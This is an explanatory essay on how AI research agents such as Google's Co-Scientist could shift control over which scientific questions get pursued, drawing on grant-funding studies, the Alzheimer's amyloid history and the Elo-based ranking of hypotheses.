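# Who controls the research agenda once AI proposes most scientific directions

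## How research directions are chosen and where AI enters

A research agenda is the set of questions that a field, a funder or a laboratory works on. Scientists can think of far more questions than they have the money, laboratory space and expert time to study, so somebody has to choose. Individual researchers, the colleagues who review their proposals, funding agencies, university departments and journal editors all share in that choice. AI systems are now also used in making it. They are built on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can read papers and draft proposals. These systems can suggest thousands of research questions and rank them by how promising they seem, but laboratories can test only a few. If AI comes to propose most research directions, much of the control over science will pass to whoever decides the ranking.

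### How scientists choose now

A microbiologist notices that one strain of bacteria survives a drug that should kill it. She now has a candidate direction, meaning a question, hypothesis or project that someone has proposed and no one has yet chosen. To pursue it she needs money. Funders often publish calls, which reserve money for a named topic, and if this year's call is about vaccines, she has to adapt her proposal or wait. Peer reviewers, who are other scientists in the field, then score the proposal against its rivals, and the agency funds as many as it can afford. Later, a hiring committee will weigh her grants and papers, and journals, which are known to favor positive results, will choose which of hers to publish. She knows all this in advance, so she drops some ideas before writing about them, and nobody else ever sees those ideas.

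Nobody in this example gives her an order, but the reviewers, the people who write the calls for proposals and the hiring committee have agenda-setting power, meaning they can influence which candidate directions scientists pursue.

The arrangement has known faults much older than AI. One is herding, in which many researchers or funders choose the same direction because others have chosen it or because they all follow the same signal. Herding can be sensible for each person, since a popular topic has reviewers who understand it and editors who want papers on it, and still be bad for the field, as critics say happened in Alzheimer's research. Another is the Matthew effect, which the sociologist Robert Merton named in 1968 after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Merton had noticed that eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar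 work. The term now covers the tendency of people with recognition or funding to receive more of it than the merit of their work explains. Economists and sociologists have since measured the effect in grant programmes, including a Dutch one for early-career researchers.

Both faults hurt exploratory research, which pursues directions that few people have studied and that will probably fail but might open a new area. Such work lacks broad support and often has no famous sponsor. It is protected, so far as anything protects it, by pluralism, meaning a lasting variety of questions, methods and decision-makers. If one agency turns the microbiologist down, she can try another, but this helps only while the agencies' preferences differ.

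### Four points of control

Choosing a research direction can be split into four jobs. Different people can do each one, and AI may take over some without the others.

1. **Searching:** deciding which data and literature to look through for ideas.
2. **Generating:** coming up with the candidate directions.
3. **Ranking:** putting the candidates in order by some ranking objective, which is the quantity or set of criteria that counts as "better", such as predicted citations or expert ratings.
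4. **Paying:** funding the experiments that test the candidates.

The microbiologist searched the literature and generated her own hypotheses, her peers ranked them, and an agency paid for the work. AI can combine these jobs, which used to be separate. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, for example, is an AI research agent built on language models that reads the literature, then proposes and ranks hypotheses with little step-by-step instruction. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) explains that the company is giving some independent scientists access to the agent, along with funding for the laboratory experiments that test its hypotheses. One firm then has a hand in generating hypotheses, ranking them and paying for the tests. This isn't sinister, and a scientist who dislikes the ranking can still go to an ordinary funder, as long as that funder doesn't rely on the same ranking.

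AI's influence on research directions at the search stage is easy to overlook. The philosopher of science Donal Khosrowi points out in *Automating Pursuitworthiness* that published research is a heavily filtered sample of the ideas researchers have had, because strategy, funding and publication bias have each removed some. An AI system that learns from the literature therefore learns from the ideas that survived past research agendas, and its data leave out those that researchers dropped in private. Some of the 17 researchers interviewed for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, by the non-profit AI institute Ai2, had a related worry about tools that retrieve only the studies that support a favoured hypothesis.

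Ranking usually happens more than once. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, separates the decision about which searches and simulations the machine should run from the decision about which few proposals get time at a real facility. People mostly watch the facility decision, but by then the machine has already dropped most of the candidates and the committee sees only a shortlist. Even a committee with full formal authority may therefore never see an idea that the machine ranked low.

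### Executing a goal and helping to set one

Most well-known uses of AI in science do not set the research agenda. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which scientists had already wanted to know for decades. Khosrowi calls this an execution-level task, in which human investigators decide the question, the kind of answer they want and why it matters, and the machine searches a space of possible answers too large for them to cover. He thinks such systems tend to do well where scientists understand the boundaries of the problem, have large, good datasets, and lack strong hunches about where to look.

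Khosrowi distinguishes AI systems that help researchers carry out their work, such as AlphaFold, from those that help plan it and set the agenda. Systems of the second kind predict coming discoveries or recommend questions, hypotheses and experiments, and so help decide what is worth pursuing. He also warns that a recommendation can come true because it changes what scientists do, which makes such a system hard to judge by its accuracy.

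The line between setting a research agenda and executing it is less sharp in practice than on paper. Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. He set the goal, so in one sense the agent only executed it, but the agent also chose the three drugs that went to the laboratory for testing. A reasonable test of whether that counts as agenda-setting is how much choice the human's goal left open. "Find the structure of this protein" leaves almost none, "find something that helps with fibrosis" leaves a lot, and "tell me what to work on" leaves nearly all of it.

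### Why the order matters more as ideas get cheaper

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) calculates what a ranking is worth by treating discovery as a search with expensive tests. For example, a drug company might want a molecule that binds to a target protein. Each possible molecule either contains or lacks each of N building blocks, so there are 2^N possible molecules, or more than a billion when N is 30. A predictive model, which may be a chemist's intuition or an AI, assigns each molecule a probability of success, q. Each test costs c, and the first success is worth 1.

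The best policy is then simple. Rank the molecules by q, test from the top, stop at the first success, and give up once q falls below c, because from there on a test costs more than it promises to return. If the company is willing to go down to rank z, its chance of finding a drug is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_z),

and the expected number of tests is the sum, over the ranks, of the chance that the search gets that far without a success.

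In an invented example, each test costs a tenth of what a success is worth, and the company runs at most three tests, stopping at the first success. A poor predictor cannot tell the molecules apart and gives each a 10% chance. The company then succeeds 27% of the time, runs 2.7 tests on average and breaks even. A better predictor finds molecules with chances of 30%, 20% and 10%. The company then succeeds about half the time, runs about 2.3 tests on average and comes out ahead by 27% of the value of a success. The laboratory is the same in both cases, so the gain comes from the better ranking. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that AI and testing capacity are complements, meaning that each makes the other worth more, and that the gains from AI may not arrive without heavy investment in testing.

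Their basic model assumes that every success is worth the same, that the company has no rivals and that it does not value what it learns along the way. They then relax these assumptions. If payoffs differ, then of two candidates with the same expected value, the one less likely to succeed should be tested first. If the company wants to improve its predictor, an unlikely candidate may deserve an early test because the result would be informative. Changing the objective can therefore change the testing order even when the candidates and their probabilities stay the same. This matters for control because people broadly agree on the objective for a drug that must bind to a protein, but they don't agree on one for deciding what microbiology should study next, so somebody has to choose it.

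The choice of ranking objective matters more when the list of candidates is longer. Suppose a field can run 100 tests. With 200 candidates, half go untested, and a mediocre idea has a decent chance of being tested under almost any ranking. With 10,000 candidates, 99% go untested. If two rankings were unrelated, their top hundreds would share about 50 candidates on average from a list of 200, but only about one from a list of 10,000. Real rankings resemble each other somewhat, so the true overlap would be larger, but with long lists, whoever sets the ranking objective still decides nearly everything about what the field tests.

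A list of 10,000 machine-made ideas may contain only 200 distinct ones in different words. An experiment by Pal and colleagues, cited by DeBardeleben, gives this concern some support. They let a graph-based system generate ideas for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, new concepts no longer took it farther from its starting point, though it kept finding new links among the concepts it had. Such repetition leaves fewer real options to choose from. It also makes the search and generation stages more important, because ranking cannot select a direction that isn't on the list.

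A more serious objection is that capable AI should make ranking and testing easier too. DeBardeleben accepts this up to a point, but he answers that reasoning cannot supply a measurement nobody has made, and that beam time at an accelerator or the growth of a cell culture will not speed up the way computation does. Automated ranking is not good yet either. On a benchmark he describes, the better of two scoring methods was still far from reliable, and the benchmark used hypotheses that scientists had already published. He also worries that if a system scores projects one at a time, each can look plausible while all of them rest on the same mistaken assumption.

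### How far AI proposes directions in late 2026

In most fields, the idea that AI will propose most scientific directions is still a projection. Google DeepMind has an incentive to promote its agents, yet in July 2026 it was still asking funders what to do if agents propose the top hypotheses for a whole field. But recent surveys show that scientists now routinely ask AI about ideas.

The most detailed figures come from Liao, Shan and Chatterji's *Science at the Frontier* (2026), which analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a special ChatGPT plan. According to OpenAI's summary page, also titled *Science at the Frontier*, 68% of them used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. Scientists needed only three relevant messages in the study period to be counted, according to *科学家拿AI干什么* (2026), an account of the study by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. The same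 account reports that, among messages about ideas, scientists supplied a specific question in about 35%, asked ChatGPT to refine an existing idea in about 36%, and asked it to propose research questions in about 23%. The remaining 6% or so fitted none of these categories. Liao and colleagues found that requests for research questions cluster at the exploring stage, and that scientists usually bring their own question once they start to develop one.

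Less than a quarter of these conversations ask ChatGPT to generate ideas. The share is probably lower among scientists in general, because the participants had signed up for an AI research plan and were already keen on the technology. Software sorted the messages, and to protect privacy, no person read them. Asking for ideas also doesn't mean working on them. Liao himself called it an open question how many AI ideas end up in papers, according to 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a Chinese news report on the research. The same report quotes the research-integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik, who fears that AI-suggested ideas will cluster around the same hot topics.

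The shortage of tests, on the other hand, has already begun to affect research. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed more than 600 scientists. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages such as physical experiments, as Hall reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* for *Scientific American*. The sample came from online panels, so heavy AI users may be over-represented, and the study, like the ChatGPT study, comes from a company that sells the tools. But a growing backlog is an awkward finding for a seller, which makes it a little easier to believe. The study also found "a tilt toward safer questions".

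Tests of AI systems, like the surveys, suggest that AI is better at pursuing a question than at finding one. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, rate design aids such as AlphaFold as strong and tools that generate questions as subtler in their effect. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) reports experiments in which AI systems investigated a small controlled system with three variables. The bottleneck was starting and sustaining a chain of hypotheses. Part of the problem came from two practices that scientists rightly value: preferring the simpler model and running the next experiment where rival models disagree. If every rival model omits the same effect, the experiments settle small differences between the models and may never test the conditions where the missing effect would show up. The paper suggests spreading early experiments over wide unmeasured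 gaps, then following up on odd results.

The projection looks closest in mathematics, because a computer can both generate a proof and check it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 open problems. Even there, the model mostly worked in Khosrowi's execution mode, answering questions that the company had chosen.

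## Dutch early-career grants and Alzheimer's research: herding before AI

Whether AI improves or worsens the choice of research directions depends on how well people were already choosing them. Two cases are unusually well documented. A Dutch funder kept the scores of everyone who applied for a major early-career grant, so sociologists could follow applicants who barely won or barely lost. In Alzheimer's research, one explanation of the disease drew most of the money for decades, and scientists on both sides have publicly described how that happened.

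### What a narrow win was worth

The main Dutch science funder, NWO, gives a €250,000 grant called the Veni to researchers who have recently finished a PhD. Committees score the proposals and fund all those above a cut-off and none below it. The main difficulty in studying the Matthew effect is that grant winners may do better later simply because they were better scientists to begin with. To get around this, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared applicants just above and just below the cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity design. These applicants have nearly the same score, and a slightly different committee might well have swapped them. If their careers then diverge, the likely cause is the grant.

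The careers did diverge. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers:

| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Held a full professorship 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After four years the narrow winners had collected about €40,000 more in further grants than the narrow losers. After eight years the gap was about €180,000, and the winners' total was more than double the losers', not counting the Veni. There was no such jump between other neighbours in the ranking, as one would expect if the grant caused the difference.

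Publications and citations show no jump at the funding line, either before or after the competition, which suggests that the winners' later success didn't come from the money letting them do better research. Bol and colleagues think reviewers treated the earlier award as a sign of quality, though they say the winners may also have had more time to write good proposals.

Some narrow losers also stopped applying. Among those who did apply for a mid-career grant, 25% of narrow losers won one (10 out of 40), against 44% of narrow winners (26 out of 59). If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won instead of 10%, closing 5 points of the 16-point gap between the groups. If the missing applications had succeeded at the winners' rate, the gap would have closed by about 8 points. By this rough estimate, between a third and a half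 of the gap comes from people who gave up. The true share may be smaller, since those who gave up may have had worse chances than those who carried on.

A much larger replication found a weaker effect and attributed even more of it to rejected applicants not applying again. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) collected 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Of the people with early funding, 26% later won more, against 15% of those without it. Close to the funding line the difference shrank to 20% against 18%, so most of the raw gap reflected differences between the applicants. In a statistical model covering all applicants, an average winner had a 36% chance of applying again within five years and an average loser 29%, while reviewers gave past winners no higher scores. The study tracked people only within a single funder, so it would have missed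 losers who won money elsewhere. The Dutch effect may be larger because one scheme is the main source of money for young scientists there, so a rejection from it discourages them more.

None of this shows that funders should spread money evenly. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reasonably argues that some concentration is proper if some researchers really are better. The Dutch result is harder to defend this way because it concerns applicants whom the committees could hardly tell apart, which is also an argument for choosing among them by lottery.

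These studies tracked people and money but did not record what anyone worked on, so the link to the research agenda is an inference, though a modest one. Scientists who keep winning grants get to pursue their questions, while those who stop applying no longer propose theirs. In *How success breeds success in the sciences*, Zuckerman (2018) reports De Vaan's argument that groundbreaking work may go undone because the people who would do it are unknown or discouraged.

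### How a field settled on amyloid

In the Dutch case the favoured thing was a person. In Alzheimer's research it was an idea.

Alzheimer's disease leaves two kinds of protein deposit in the brain, plaques of a fragment called beta-amyloid and tangles of a protein called tau. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed the amyloid cascade hypothesis, which holds that amyloid builds up first and causes the tangles, cell death and dementia. There was good evidence for it. People with certain rare mutations develop Alzheimer's before 65, and those mutations raise amyloid levels. In the 1990s a company bred mice with such a human mutation. Their brains filled with plaques and their memory failed, and clearing the amyloid partly restored their memory.

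There were also early reasons for doubt. In 1991 a pathologist reported plaques in the brains of old people who had died without signs of dementia. Guth (2026) points out in *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* that even Hardy and Higgins wrote that amyloid could be a response to injury. Critics took up that possibility and argued that plaques are a result of the disease rather than its cause.

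The journalist Sharon Begley described what happened to some of these critics in *The Maddening Saga of How an Alzheimer's 'Cabal' Thwarted Progress* (2019), an article for the health news site STAT based on more than two dozen interviews. Ruth Itzhaki, a neurobiologist in Manchester, found a herpes virus in the brains of people who had died with Alzheimer's. Nearly half a dozen journals rejected her paper on the finding before a less prestigious one accepted it. In 2004 she applied for a fellowship meant for work that challenges orthodoxy. One reviewer gave her top scores, but her application failed because two others dismissed the topic. When she applied for other funding in 2010, a reviewer objected that few of her papers had appeared in the most highly regarded journals, so the journals' rejections became a reason to deny her funding as well.

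Other scientists told Begley similar stories about grants. Rachael Neve, who had helped discover one of the amyloid mutations, said an official at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) advised her to collaborate with "the amyloid people" or lose her funding. She left the field. A former grant reviewer, writing for the Good Science Project, recalls that colleagues on a panel were angry at applicants who did not accept the amyloid hypothesis.

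Drug companies had their own reasons to herd. Raymond Tesi, who wanted to start a company focused on brain inflammation, told Begley, "If you weren't doing amyloid, you could barely get a meeting." He said every company asked the same academic experts what to do and got the same answer. Another industry scientist explained that an executive whose amyloid drug failed could say the smartest academics had recommended it, while one who had backed something else and failed could not use that defense.

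Estimates of how heavily Alzheimer's research favored amyloid vary with what is counted. Tesi estimated that in 2015 about 90% of all spending on Alzheimer's research and drug development assumed that removing amyloid was the way to a treatment. He had been turned away many times, so his figure deserves some suspicion, and amyloid's share of trials is much lower. Guth classified 497 mid-stage and late-stage trials that ended between 2010 and 2026, of which 153, or 31%, targeted amyloid. *The Evolution of Randomized Clinical Trial Designs to Assess Therapeutics in Alzheimer Disease* (Aumont, Therriault and colleagues, 2025), which covers only published trials, reports 36% for 2007 to 2024.

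These counts understate the concentration, because many of the other trials tested drugs for symptoms and did not try to change the course of the disease. Among the trials in Aumont and colleagues' data that did try to change its course, amyloid's share was nearly two thirds, assuming that all the amyloid trials belong in that group. Amyloid trials were also bigger, and Guth found that 11 of the 12 largest targeted amyloid. Amyloid's share later fell for a while, to about a fifth of published trials in 2019 to 2021.

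### What the drugs show, and the field's defence

After many failures, two antibodies that clear amyloid reached patients. The US drug regulator approved lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024. In lecanemab's main trial, patients on the drug declined 27% less over 18 months than patients on placebo, a difference of only 0.45 points on an 18-point scale.

Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins* (2026), a review by an organisation that pools medical evidence, is less favourable. It combines 17 trials with 20,342 participants and rates the effect on memory, thinking and dementia severity after 18 months as trivial. Brain swelling affected 119 in every 1,000 people on the antibodies, compared with 12 on placebo, although many of these cases may have shown up only on a scan.

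Defenders of the drugs fairly object that 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or that companies had withdrawn, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) noted, and that some of these drugs barely cleared any plaque. The Alzheimer's Association made the same objection, according to HealthDay, and says the approved drugs slow decline meaningfully. The pooled average is therefore a poor guide to whether a patient should take lecanemab. It is more informative about the approach as a whole, which appears to have yielded little after decades of work.

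Clearing amyloid seems to help a little, which would be odd if amyloid were irrelevant, but it helps much less than one would expect if amyloid were the main thing sustaining the disease. Timing may explain why the benefit is so small. Guth notes that in 2025 an antibody that had failed in people with symptoms gave the first sign of delaying dementia in people with inherited Alzheimer's who had started treatment before symptoms appeared. If that result holds up, the amyloid camp was right about the cause but wrong for years about when to treat.

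The best defense of the field is that it followed its strongest evidence. Genetics pointed to amyloid, and no rival idea had comparable evidence. John Hardy has said that he was drawn to genetics because it makes no assumption about the cause of a disease. In his comment on *The Bad Medicine of Doctored* (2025), a page on the Alzheimer's news site Alzforum, he adds that the risk of the common late-onset form also depends largely on how well the brain clears amyloid. Hardy has consulted for the makers of both approved drugs, but geneticists' findings don't depend on his consulting.

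Hardy was answering *Doctored*, a book in which the journalist Charles Piller linked the field's failures to research fraud. The best-known case is a 2006 paper by Sylvain Lesné on a supposedly toxic form of amyloid. Hardy replies that other laboratories could not reproduce it, that researchers soon distrusted it, and that the major reviews of the hypothesis never cited it. Piller (2025) answers that science can take years or decades to correct itself and wastes money in the meantime. Hardy seems right on the narrow point, since the genetic case never rested on Lesné's paper. But herding doesn't need fraud, because honest people with a good hypothesis can crowd out the others just as well.

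Twenty-five researchers also signed a letter to the *New York Times* against Piller's account. One of them was Malú Tansey, who six years earlier had told Begley that a senior professor interrupted her first talk as a junior faculty member to say that inflammation had nothing to do with Alzheimer's. She then moved much of her work to Parkinson's disease. Her positions are consistent, since a researcher can think a field is honest but too narrow. Dennis Selkoe, a leading amyloid researcher who also signed the letter, told Begley he had no doubt that broader research would have brought more progress. He blamed low NIH funding, but the admission carries more weight coming from him than from researchers who lost grants.

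The ideas neglected in favor of amyloid have had discouraging results so far. Guth counts 321 trials of other approaches, almost all of which failed, including trials of recent drugs that hit their intended targets. Tau looks a little better. In November 2026, researchers reported that patients on one dose of diranersen, a drug that lowers tau, had declined 38% less than the comparison group after 96 weeks (Volpe, 2026, *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*). However, the trial had missed its main goal, and by then everyone in it knew they could receive the drug. A defender of amyloid can reasonably say that the field lost little by ignoring ideas that don't work. A critic can reply that these ideas reached trials with far less basic research behind them. Nobody can rerun the 1990s with the money divided differently, so the Alzheimer's case can't settle how much the field lost by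 concentrating on amyloid.

### Evidence from many fields at once

The deaths of leading scientists come closer to an experiment. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research. They used the similarity between papers to define a small subfield around each scientist's work, then compared it with similar subfields whose stars were still alive.

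After a star scientist died, their collaborators published about a fifth less in the subfield. People who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and within about five years their extra papers had made up for the loss. Many of them were new to the subfield. They drew on different earlier literature, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

Few of the stars were editing journals or sitting on NIH review panels when they died, so they probably had not been blocking rivals directly. It seems more likely that outsiders avoided subfields with a dominant figure. Fewer outsiders came in where the star's collaborators still tightly controlled the subfield. A field can therefore be closed to new ideas without anyone rejecting one, and most of this would not appear in a record of rejected proposals. The result comes from the life sciences, and it does not show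 that a star's presence is bad on balance, since stars also build the fields that outsiders later want to enter.

Ordinary scientists mostly stay close to what they know. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) treated biomedical knowledge as a network of chemicals linked by published relationships. Using millions of papers and patents from 30 years, they found that scientists tended to study chemicals that already had many links, and pairs that were already close together in the network. These habits grew more conservative over time.

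The researchers then simulated thousands of other strategies on a sample of the network and counted how many experiments each needed to uncover it. The usual, cautious strategy worked well when little was known. Once a field had matured, riskier choices uncovered the network much faster, and so did publishing failed experiments, because scientists stopped repeating them. The cautious strategy still suits a career that depends on steady output, so scientists face the same incentive problem as the drug executives. The simulation treats all new links as equally valuable, but in medicine a further fact about a central molecule may be worth more than a first fact about an obscure one.

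*The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* similarly reports that biomedical scientists have connected only a small percentage of the known facts about compounds, genes and diseases, and that they connect facts faster when the original papers are close together in the citation network. Crowding may also make findings less reliable. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* used large automated experiments to check tens of thousands of published claims about how drugs affect genes, and found that claims from tightly connected groups with shared methods replicated less often than claims from scattered groups.

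Reviewers also filter proposals. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment in a real grant competition at a leading US medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 proposals to each of 142 expert reviewers, which produced 2,130 scores. The reviewers did not know who had written the proposals. The researchers measured novelty by checking whether a proposal combined medical subject terms that earlier papers had not combined.

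Slightly novel proposals scored a little higher than conventional ones, but scores fell for highly novel ones. Reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own specialty, perhaps because they saw more of the flaws. Reviewers were assigned at random, so the pattern can't be explained by harsher reviewers getting the more novel proposals. The highly novel proposals may also have been worse on average, in which case the low scores were correct, and the researchers had no independent measure of quality that could completely rule this out.

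### Whether science has become less disruptive

If caution has grown, one might expect fewer papers that change the direction of a field. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, reported exactly that from 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They used an index that depends on what later authors cite. For a given paper, let F be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B the number that cite both it and its references, and R the number that cite only its references. The index is

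(F − B) / (F + B + R).

If ten later papers fall into these groups as 6, 2 and 2, the index is (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4. A score near 1 means that later authors stopped citing the older work, as if the new paper had replaced it, while a score near −1 means that they cited the old and new work together. Park and colleagues counted citations over five years and found that papers' average score fell by more than 90% in every broad field between 1945 and 2010.

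Critics have attacked the measurement. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, looked at papers for which the database lists no references. B and R are both zero for these papers, so their index is 1 as soon as anyone cites them. Such records are often errors, and they are more common among old papers, so they make the past look disruptive. Once Holst and colleagues accounted for them, most of the decline disappeared. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, also found that longer reference lists lower the index even if the science hasn't changed, because a later paper is more likely to cite both a work and its references.

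Park and colleagues replied that the decline remains when they allow for papers without references. The size of the decline now looks much less certain than first reported, and whether there was one at all is still disputed. Their data also show that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly steady while the total number of papers grew enormously. This is less worrying, and it could come from growth in routine papers as easily as from herding. The studies of deaths and of novel proposals are better evidence on lost exploration because they compare like with like.

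### How independent the decisions were

A neglected idea survives if someone disagrees with the majority. Suppose ten funders each have a one in five chance of backing a good but unfashionable proposal. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If they all follow the same ranking, they all make the same decision, and the chance is 20%. With real funders, the chance is somewhere in between. In Alzheimer's research it was probably uncomfortably close to 20%, since the companies, journals and NIH panels were listening to many of the same people.

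But they never quite reached it. Itzhaki did find a journal. The Alzheimer's Association, whose reviewers had turned her down, later gave $1 million to Tesi's company for its work on inflammation. NIH eventually paid for a trial of an antiviral drug, and by 2019 fewer drug trials targeted amyloid. These changes came late, after some careers had already ended.

AI should be judged against human control of the research agenda, which was already concentrated and favoured earlier winners and familiar ideas. But the mistakes in that system came from thousands of separate people with different information, tastes and grudges. An AI ranking could be fairer and better informed than any of those people and still do more damage if they all relied on it.

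## Google's AI co-scientist: ranking by a contest between hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist ranks research ideas by making them compete in pairs. Juraj Gottweis, Vivek Natarajan and their colleagues at Google first described it in early 2025. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, the peer-reviewed version, appeared in Nature on 19 May 2026, and Google announced the same day that it would open the system to individual scientists. Many laboratories may therefore soon use one company's method of ranking ideas.

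### From a research goal to a shortlist

The scientist begins by typing in a goal. A few sentences are enough, according to a 2025 feature in Nature, and the scientist can attach background papers. The goal can be fairly narrow. PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* reports that, in the liver fibrosis study, Peltz's team asked how drugs might target epigenomic mechanisms, which are chemical changes that alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence.

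A supervisor program then breaks the goal into steps and assigns them to six specialised agents, all built on Google's Gemini model and described in Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026). The Generation agent reads the literature and proposes a first batch of hypotheses. The Reflection agent reviews each one for correctness, quality and novelty, as a peer reviewer would, and checks its claims against papers and databases. Most of the system's computing goes into this checking. The Proximity agent groups similar hypotheses so that the search covers more than one area.

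The hypotheses then enter what Google calls the idea tournament, where the Ranking agent has the model debate the merits of two at a time and picks a winner. In the 2025 design, the leading hypotheses got a debate of several rounds and the weaker ones got a single quick comparison. The Evolution agent combines and rewrites the leaders. Its rewrites compete alongside the originals, so a good idea isn't lost if its rewrite is bad. The Meta-review agent looks for patterns across the debates, uses them to improve the next round, and writes the final report.

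After many rounds, the scientist receives a document that can run to tens or hundreds of pages and mainly presents the best-rated hypotheses. The system can explore thousands of directions, so the scientist never reads about most of them.

The top-ranked hypotheses get longer debates, and the Evolution agent builds on them, so an idea that loses its first matches by bad luck gets less development than one that wins them. This resembles the Matthew effect on a small scale. Google's designers had a good reason for favoring the leaders, since it avoids wasting computation on hopeless ideas, but funding committees give the same reason for backing earlier winners.

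### How the tournament keeps score

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Each hypothesis has a rating, R, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected result of a match. For hypotheses A and B, the expected score of A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

After the match, A's new rating is

R_A + K × (S − E),

where S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K is a constant that controls how far one match can move a rating.

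In the 2025 design, a new hypothesis, A, starts with a rating of 1200. If it meets B, which has climbed to 1400, the exponent is 200/400, or 0.5, and 10 to the power 0.5 is about 3.16. A's expected score is therefore 1/4.16, or 0.24, so A should win about one match in four. If K is 32, a common value in chess, a win gains A 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, which raises it to 1224 and drops B to 1376. A loss changes the ratings less because it is the expected result, and A loses only 32 × 0.24, or about 8 points.

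A language model decides which hypothesis wins each match, whereas the rules decide a chess game, so the ranking depends on how good a judge the model is. Some of its mistakes will be random, and repeating matches reduces those, though slowly. If the better of two ideas wins 60% of the time, a single match puts the wrong one ahead in four cases out of ten, and a best-of-five series still does so in about three. Repetition doesn't correct a consistent bias. If the model tends to prefer ideas that resemble well-cited papers, or that come with a neat mechanism, more matches will only make the ranking reflect that preference more precisely.

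The ratings are also relative, so the best of a bad batch still ranks first, and a rating of 1500 in one run can't be compared with one of 1500 in another.

Some evidence suggests that the ratings track quality. The 2025 team ran the system on very hard science questions with known answers, and higher-rated answers were more often correct. Experts who judged its output on 11 open research goals also preferred it to the output of other AI models, though the sample was small. The first test is more objective, but it measures whether the judge can recognise a correct answer, which is a different skill from knowing which open question deserves a laboratory's next two years.

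### Who decides what counts as better

The ranking objective in Co-Scientist has several parts, and different parties set them.

| Part | Who sets it | What the user can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The research goal | The user | Write any goal that the safety filter allows |
| The criteria | Google, unless the user adds to them; the 2025 defaults were fit with the goal, plausibility, novelty, testability and safety | State preferences and constraints in words |
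| The trade-off between criteria in each match | Gemini's judgement | Ask for a different emphasis and hope the model follows it |
| Goals the system refuses | Google, through classifiers that flag unethical requests | Rephrase, or use another tool |
| What the laboratory tests | The scientist | Pick any hypothesis in the report, or none |

The refusals seem reasonable, since Google had outsiders evaluate the system for misuse in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But the same filter might block a scientist who studies dangerous microbes for good reasons, and Google decides how strict the filter is.

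The trade-off between criteria is the hardest part to see. Suppose hypothesis A scores 9 out of 10 for novelty and 3 for feasibility, while B scores 5 and 8. A laboratory that gives novelty a weight of 0.7 and feasibility 0.3 gets

A: 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.2
B: 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.9

and tests A. Swap the weights and the totals are

A: 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.8
B: 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.1

so the laboratory tests B. The tipping point comes where novelty has a weight of 5/9, or about 0.56. Equal weights, which most people would call neutral, favor B by 6.5 to 6.

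Co-Scientist's judge compares two hypotheses in a debate and picks a winner, rather than adding up weighted scores. But choosing between a bold idea and a practical one still requires trading novelty against feasibility. A user could read and dispute numerical weights, but would have to infer a model's implicit weights from its choices.

### What the laboratory tests found

The argument that the system works rests mostly on three biomedical cases. In the first, Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Scientists picked some of them to test, and those drugs inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Because scientists chose which drugs to test, it is hard to tell how much of the success was due to the tournament. Also, many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish later fail in patients.

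In the fibrosis case, the system suggested three epigenomic targets. Drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in liver organoids, which are small clumps of tissue grown from human cells.

The third case, from Imperial College London, is the most interesting because the researchers already knew the answer. José Penadés and his colleagues study cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. It was puzzling that cf-PICIs turn up in many bacterial species, because they travel in particles that need a tail to attach to a bacterium, and a given tail usually fits only a few kinds of bacteria. The team found that cf-PICIs make their own shells and take tails from various phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The different tails let them enter different species.

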